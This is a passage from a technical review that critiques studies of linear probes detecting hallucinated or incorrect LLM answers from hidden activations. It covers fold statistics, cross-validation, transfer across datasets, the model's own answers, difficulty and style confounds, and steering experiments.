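In the six-way comparison on Qwen2-7B, the AUCs range from 0.886 to 0.921, each with a standard deviation of about 0.04 between folds. The deviation measures how much one method's score changes from fold to fold, and much of that change probably affects every method, so these figures alone don't establish that the six are tied. For an AUC of 0.91, sampling about 163 questions should produce a deviation of only about 0.02, so some folds probably contain harder questions than others.

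A comparison of two methods should use the difference between their scores on each fold. The invented scores in the next table show why. The centroid scores have a mean of 0.913 and a standard deviation of about 0.04. The two QDA columns contain the same five scores in different orders, so both have a mean of 0.921 and the same standard deviation.

| Fold | Centroid | QDA, first case | QDA, second case |
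|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.855 | 0.863 | 0.948 |
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.928 |
| 3 | 0.920 | 0.928 | 0.898 |
| 4 | 0.940 | 0.948 | 0.863 |
| 5 | 0.960 | 0.968 | 0.968 |

In the first case, QDA is better by 0.008 on every fold, which would be strong evidence for a real advantage. In the second, the differences range from −0.077 to +0.093, so the average of 0.008 isn't evidence of one. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from a table of means and deviations, and *The Confidence Manifold* reports no paired differences for this comparison.

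Even paired differences need a correction, because any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their data. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed one that makes the standard error 1.5 times as large for five folds. With this correction and standard deviations of 0.04 across folds, QDA's lead of 0.008 would be significant at the 5% level only if the two methods' fold scores had a correlation above about 0.99. The loss of 0.027 from using two prototypes per class would be significant with a correlation above about 0.93, which is quite plausible for two rules that use the same eight numbers. The two-prototype loss is therefore probably real, but QDA's gain is uncertain.

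The "±" values in the label-budget experiment seem to measure something different from those in the six-way comparison. With 400 labels, the centroid rule's deviation is 0.004, about a tenth of its deviation in the six-way comparison, so this is probably the deviation between seeds after averaging over the folds. If so, the centroid rule's leads at 200 and 400 labels are about 1.7 and 2.5 standard errors, ignoring the pairing. But all five seeds use the same 817 questions, so repeating the experiment with new seeds doesn't show how the result would change with new questions. The paper's paired t-tests, which compare probes with entropy-based methods, have the same limitation because they use seeds as the repeated measurements.

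A paired bootstrap on the held-out scores would be better. It draws questions at random with replacement, computes both methods' AUCs on the same draw, records the difference, and repeats this about a thousand times. Lee and colleagues used paired bootstrap tests to compare ways of choosing layers, including LayerMix, which averages the predictions of full-width probes on five layers. LayerMix beat a probe on the single best layer by 0.002 on average, and the difference was significant in six of the nine conditions after correction for multiple tests. Differences as small as those between the simple classifiers can therefore be measured with enough data. But the paper doesn't describe resampling whole questions, and resampling individual answers would overstate the certainty if several of them belong to one question. It also doesn't report a paired bootstrap test comparing full width with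 PLS.

### Nested cross-validation

With nested cross-validation, researchers choose the number of dimensions without using the test fold:

1. Set aside one outer fold.
2. Run a second cross-validation on the remaining data to choose the number of dimensions.
3. Refit the projection and the classifier on all of the remaining data with that number.
4. Score the outer fold, and repeat for the other outer folds.

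Cho and colleagues conclude from their nested check that selecting the number of dimensions doesn't inflate their results. But the "standard" scores in that check use a fixed 8 dimensions, so the comparison only shows whether a selected number does better than 8. To measure the inflation, they would need to compare the nested score with the best score from the dimension sweep on the same folds.

The check has two other gaps. The search covers only the number of dimensions, although the choice of layer affects the AUC far more. The inner folds are stratified but not grouped by question, so answers to the same question can land in different folds and influence the number of dimensions chosen, though not the final score on the outer fold.

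Lee and colleagues reran their full pipeline with nested folds, and the AUCs changed by at most 0.010. That is small for an AUC near 0.95, but nearly as large as the average gap of 0.011 between full width and five PLS dimensions. They list the best layers according to the full-width probe, and if they scored PLS on those same layers, the comparison slightly favours full width.

### Thresholds and calibration

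AUC gives little sense of how many mistakes a detector would make. If the scores for correct and incorrect answers form bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts 90% of the correct answers also accepts 27% of the incorrect ones at an AUC of 0.91, and 14% at 0.952. Small gains matter more near the top of the scale. Lee and colleagues estimate that increasing AUC from 0.941 to 0.954 removes 15 to 20% of the false positives when the threshold catches 90% of the positives (a recall of 0.90).

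Two rules with the same AUC can also need different amounts of calibration before their scores are usable as probabilities. Logistic regression produces probabilities directly, whereas the centroid rule's confidence depends on the units of the coordinates. But fitting PLS and logistic regression to the same answers can make those probabilities too extreme. In the paraphrasing test on Qwen2-7B, for example, the AUC fell from 0.998 in training to 0.926 on new questions. If the scores for correct and incorrect answers followed bell curves of the same width, an unpenalised probe would give a typical new correct answer a probability of about 98% instead of the correct 89%. Fitting a calibration curve to held-out answers would correct this without changing the AUC.

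## New datasets and the model's own answers

The comparisons so far tested classifiers on the same kind of answers they were trained on. In practice, a probe would have to work on questions from other sources and on answers the model wrote itself. Either change can lower the AUC by 0.2 or more, whereas the choice between the centroid rule, LDA and QDA changed it by only 0.008.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

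Cho and colleagues fitted probes to TruthfulQA in 5 PLS dimensions and applied them unchanged to SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. They then tried joint training on several datasets, leaving out the test dataset. The table gives average AUCs over the three test datasets. The last column is a rough ceiling from a separate experiment, with a probe fitted to each test dataset in 8 PLS dimensions.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Joint training | Fitted to each test dataset |
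|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.677 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.704 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.898 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.901 |

Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone have average AUCs from 0.39 to 0.66 on the other datasets, so most are nearly useless there. Joint training raises the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 on the five instruction-tuned models, but adds at most 0.052 on the GPT-2 models. The last column shows that GPT-2 activations contain some signal for these datasets, so a lack of signal can't fully explain the small gain. As before, either the models' size or their lack of instruction tuning could be responsible.

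Joint training may help because some of the datasets are similar, rather than because they are varied. SciQ and CommonsenseQA both consist of multiple-choice questions, so a probe tested on one may benefit mainly from training on the other. Training on CommonsenseQA alone and testing on SciQ would test this, but the paper reports single-dataset transfer only from TruthfulQA. Some scores also differ between the paper's tables. For Qwen2-1.5B, the TruthfulQA probe averages 0.532 in one table and 0.647 in another that lists the datasets separately.

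Reducing the activations to a few dimensions helps probes transfer to new datasets. On Qwen2-7B, a TruthfulQA probe that used all 3,584 coordinates had AUCs of 0.50 on SciQ, 0.47 on CommonsenseQA and 0.69 on FEVER. With 5 PLS dimensions, the AUCs were 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79. These gains are much larger than the differences between classifiers within TruthfulQA, and they may be the best practical argument for a small subspace. However, a stronger penalty on the full-width probe might have produced some of the same improvement.

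Lee and colleagues adapted probes to a new dataset using 500 labelled examples from it. On Mistral-7B, the AUCs for the six pairs of old and new datasets ranged from 0.641 to 0.746, compared with an average of 0.931 for probes trained on the full new dataset. They call this a rapid recovery, but 500 labels should be enough to do better without transfer. In the label-budget experiment on Qwen2-7B, the centroid rule reached 0.907 on TruthfulQA with only 400 labels and no other data. The models and protocols differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that starting from the old dataset hurt performance.

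### Scores below chance

On HaluEval, probes fitted to TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 across six models, while probes fitted to HaluEval reached 0.98 to 0.99. Such reversed rankings, with incorrect answers placed above correct ones, occur when the difference between the class means in the new dataset points partly in the opposite direction to the probe's weights.

Suppose a probe has the weights (1, 0). In the new dataset, the correct mean minus the incorrect mean is (−0.5, 3), and both classes have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The class means are 3.04 standard deviations apart, so a refitted probe would have an AUC of 0.98. The old probe uses only the first coordinate, where correct answers are 0.5 lower on average, so its AUC is 0.36. Reversing its sign would give 0.64, but a researcher needs labels from the new dataset to know that the sign is wrong.

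Cho and colleagues measured an absolute cosine of 0.08 between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions. They explain the low scores by saying that the direction is present but points elsewhere, but this is only part of the explanation, because a direction at right angles would give an AUC of 0.5. For Qwen2-7B, the old probe scored 0.237 and the refitted one 0.984. If activations within each class varied equally in every direction, the cosine would have to be about −0.33 to produce these scores. With a cosine as small as 0.08, the score could fall that far only if the activations varied little along the old direction, so that even a small reversed difference separated the classes. The angle between two directions therefore doesn't by itself determine how well a probe transfers.

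The refitted HaluEval scores are also suspiciously high. GPT-2 scores 0.977 there, almost as high as Qwen2-7B, but only 0.579 on SciQ. Such a small model is unlikely to judge the truth of HaluEval answers that well. A classifier that used only surface features of the text reached 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering part, so the refitted probes may rely mostly on how the answers are written.

### Kinds of error or dataset formats?

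Lee and colleagues found that the absolute cosine between the mean differences of two datasets averages 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions would average 0.013, so the datasets have a little in common, but not much. When they divided TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, the cosine between the halves was 0.85, or about 32 degrees. Sampling error can't explain the low values between datasets, because each half of TruthfulQA is a smaller sample than any of the full datasets.

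They take the contrast between 0.85 and 0.12 as evidence that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and answer style, so the cosine between them would be high whether the directions depend on the kind of hallucination or on these shared features. HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial both contain conversations, yet their directions are the least alike, with an average cosine of 0.09. This is evidence against conversational format as the main cause, though the false replies in the two datasets could still differ in style. A better experiment would present the same true and false claims in two formats, or put two kinds of error into one format.

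### From supplied answers to generated ones

A pilot by Lee and colleagues suggests that it matters a great deal whether the model generated the answers or was given them. They took 817 TruthfulQA answers generated by the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, of which 447 were factual and 370 hallucinated. A probe trained and tested on supplied answers had an AUC of 0.943. The mean difference from the supplied answers scored 0.477 on the generated ones, which is within sampling error of chance. Its cosine with the mean difference of the generated answers was −0.095. That angle is about as wide as the angle between two datasets, but a change of topic can't explain it because both sets of answers come from TruthfulQA. They don't report a probe fitted to the generated answers, so the pilot doesn't show how much signal those answers contain.

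Cho and colleagues also generated answers to 300 TruthfulQA questions and judged them automatically in two ways, by keyword overlap and with Qwen2-7B itself. The two judges often disagreed, so the researchers reported no AUC. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model's answer is a letter that is either right or wrong. On CommonsenseQA, with Qwen2-7B and 5 PLS dimensions, centroid distance had an AUC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own. The second AUC is based on 199 answers and has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance can't explain the drop. The exact size of the drop is less certain, because the paper's dimension sweep gives 0.886 for supplied answers with the same model, layer and number of dimensions.

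Some of the fall would occur even if correctness had the same direction in both settings. Suppose each of five options has a score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for wrong options and on 2.43 for the right one. If a researcher supplies the right option and a random wrong one, the AUC is 0.957. If the model instead always chooses the option with the highest score, it will be right about 87% of the time, and each of its wrong answers will have outscored the right one. The AUC between its right and wrong choices is then about 0.78.

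A probe that relies on the same evidence the model uses to choose its answer will therefore detect the model's own mistakes less reliably than supplied ones. The measured 0.688 is lower than this effect alone would predict, so a change of direction may also contribute.

### Probes trained on the model's own answers

A probe can still be trained on the model's own answers from the start. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues gave a model a question, stored the activation at the last token of the prompt, and then let the model answer. They scored each question by the position of its activation along the line from the mean activation before incorrect answers to the mean activation before correct ones. This ranks questions exactly as the centroid rule with squared distances would if it were applied to the full activation, without PLS.

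They computed the mean difference on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. As a baseline, they trained a logistic regression on a numerical representation of the question produced by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Mean difference | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
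| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

The mean difference transfers much better to other datasets from TriviaQA than from TruthfulQA, possibly because TriviaQA covers so many topics. About 160 labeled examples gave reasonable results, and 2,560 did as well as the full training set of 48,540.

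The direction fails on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems. It does well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers alone don't explain the failure. Directions fitted to GSM8K itself gave decent results, which again suggests that the signal exists but lies in another direction. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, which is low for some of them and suggests that they answered without writing out their reasoning. A probe for step-by-step solutions might behave differently.

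Some of the AUC comes from "I don't know" replies, which can be identified without a probe. The researchers counted these replies as incorrect, and the questions that received them had the lowest scores of all. They interpret the direction as a kind of confidence. Removing these replies from the test set would show how well the direction detects wrong answers when the model tries to answer.

Programming tasks have more reliable labels, because running tests shows whether a program works. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 LiveCodeBench tasks to Qwen3-4B and read the activation at the end of each prompt. The classifier standardises the activations, keeps the principal components that account for 95% of the variance, and fits an L2-regularised logistic regression. It predicted, with an AUC of 0.881, whether the model's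 first program would pass the tests. Di Cicco reports a margin of ±0.008 over 50 random splits, but every split draws on the same 444 tasks, and sampling new tasks would give a margin closer to ±0.035.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked models to judge programs that the models had written. One of their methods predicts whether the model's yes-or-no verdict is right by fitting a logistic regression in a subspace found by distributed alignment search. This search swaps activations inside the running model, and the swaps have to change its verdict, unlike the swaps on stored activations in *The Confidence Manifold*. When the programming language changed between training and testing, this method beat the best non-causal method by 0.04 on average for Qwen3-Coder-30B. It had no consistent advantage for a second model, gpt-oss-20b,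 or when the benchmark changed.

None of these three own-answer studies compares the centroid rule, LDA and QDA on the same activations. Di Cicco tried nonlinear classifiers, but only with prompt length as input. We therefore can't infer from the simple rules' close results on TruthfulQA how they would rank on a model's own answers.

### Question difficulty

A probe can predict a model's success by recognising hard questions. Suppose the model's programs pass on 90% of attempts for the easy half of the problems and 10% for the hard half. A score that only separates easy from hard problems would have an AUC of 0.90, even though it would be the same for every program written for a given problem. Di Cicco's AUC is similar, at 0.881, and his tasks come from easy, medium and hard tiers.

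Di Cicco did control for one sign of difficulty, prompt length, which had an AUC of 0.657 by itself. He predicted each coordinate of the activation from prompt length and subtracted the prediction, which lowered the probe's AUC to 0.842. So most of the signal isn't a linear effect of prompt length. But the model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so the probe may also detect which tasks need long programs. Repeating the analysis within each difficulty tier would be informative.

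Campos and colleagues had several programs per problem, so they could check whether a method for predicting correctness ranks correct programs above incorrect ones for the same problem. The methods transferred fairly well between two benchmarks, but largely by identifying problems the model tends to fail. They had limited ability to rank programs for the same problem. Identifying hard problems is enough to decide when to ask a person for help, but not to choose the best of ten programs.

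On TriviaQA, the text-only baseline beat the mean difference for five of the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, so the text of a question is enough to predict much of its difficulty there. The mean difference beat the baseline for all six models on questions about cities and notable people, which is good evidence that activations contain information about the particular model and not just about the question.

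### Answer length and wording

In the paired-answer setting, the main concern is how the answers are written rather than difficulty. Length has little effect. When Lee and colleagues removed the linear effect of length, the AUC changed by at most 0.003. Cho and colleagues balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect answers and lost 1.3%.

It is harder to rule out that the probe detects wording. *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUC of 0.926 on unseen questions in its paraphrase test, and takes this as evidence that the probe detects correctness rather than style. But the test uses only the original answer and four versions that add a fixed opening ("The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," and "Simply put,"). The answer itself doesn't change, including the last token, where the probe reads the activations. If true answers in TruthfulQA are more cautious or deny things more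 often, a probe that detects caution or denial would pass this test easily. A proper test would reword the answers themselves.

Other results add to this concern. On GPT-2, the AUC is 0.767 on TruthfulQA but only 0.634 on SciQ and 0.606 on CommonsenseQA, although TruthfulQA is designed to mislead. On Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues also asked the model whether each answer was correct and used the probability of a yes as a score. This did about as well as centroid distance on SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95. On TruthfulQA, its AUC was 0.477, compared with 0.929 for centroid distance. The gap could mean that the activations contain knowledge the model doesn't use in its replies, or that TruthfulQA's true and false answers differ in style.

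Lee and colleagues argue against such artefacts partly on the grounds that their results hold for three model families and that random labels give an AUC of 0.5. Neither point rules out a difference in style, because all three families were given the same answers and random labels would make a stylistic cue just as useless as a real signal.

### Steering

If adding a direction to the activations changes how truthfully a model answers, that direction probably reflects more than the style of the training answers. Cho and colleagues fitted directions on 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other 617. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate fell between the strongest push towards incorrect answers and the strongest push towards correct ones. The second control is a random direction orthogonal to the learned one.

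| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Random, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The effect is clear for the first three models. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, it is no larger than the largest change that a control direction produces. The paper reports an advantage of 7.3 points over the second control for Gemma-2-2B, but more than half of that comes from the control making the answers worse.

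The scoring is a bigger problem, because an answer counts as correct if it shares more words with TruthfulQA's correct answers than with its incorrect ones. Steering could raise this score by making the model write phrases such as "there is no evidence", whether or not they are true. Cho and colleagues did not report an AUC for generated answers because this scoring method and a second one gave conflicting results. Human ratings of a few hundred steered answers would show whether the 9.1-point gain on Qwen2-7B comes from more truthful answers or just from different wording.

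Lee and colleagues avoided the judging problem by measuring how often Qwen2.5-7B prefers the correct answer from a fixed list. Adding multiples of the mean difference changed this rate by 5.8 percentage points between the two extremes, and the largest positive and negative multiples each had a larger effect than any of ten random directions. Adding the weights of their logistic-regression probe had a weaker effect, even though the probe is the better classifier. Marks and Tegmark found much the same. This was a pilot with one model and one dataset. The signs also need checking, because Lee and colleagues define the mean difference as pointing towards hallucinated answers but report that adding it moves the model away from them.
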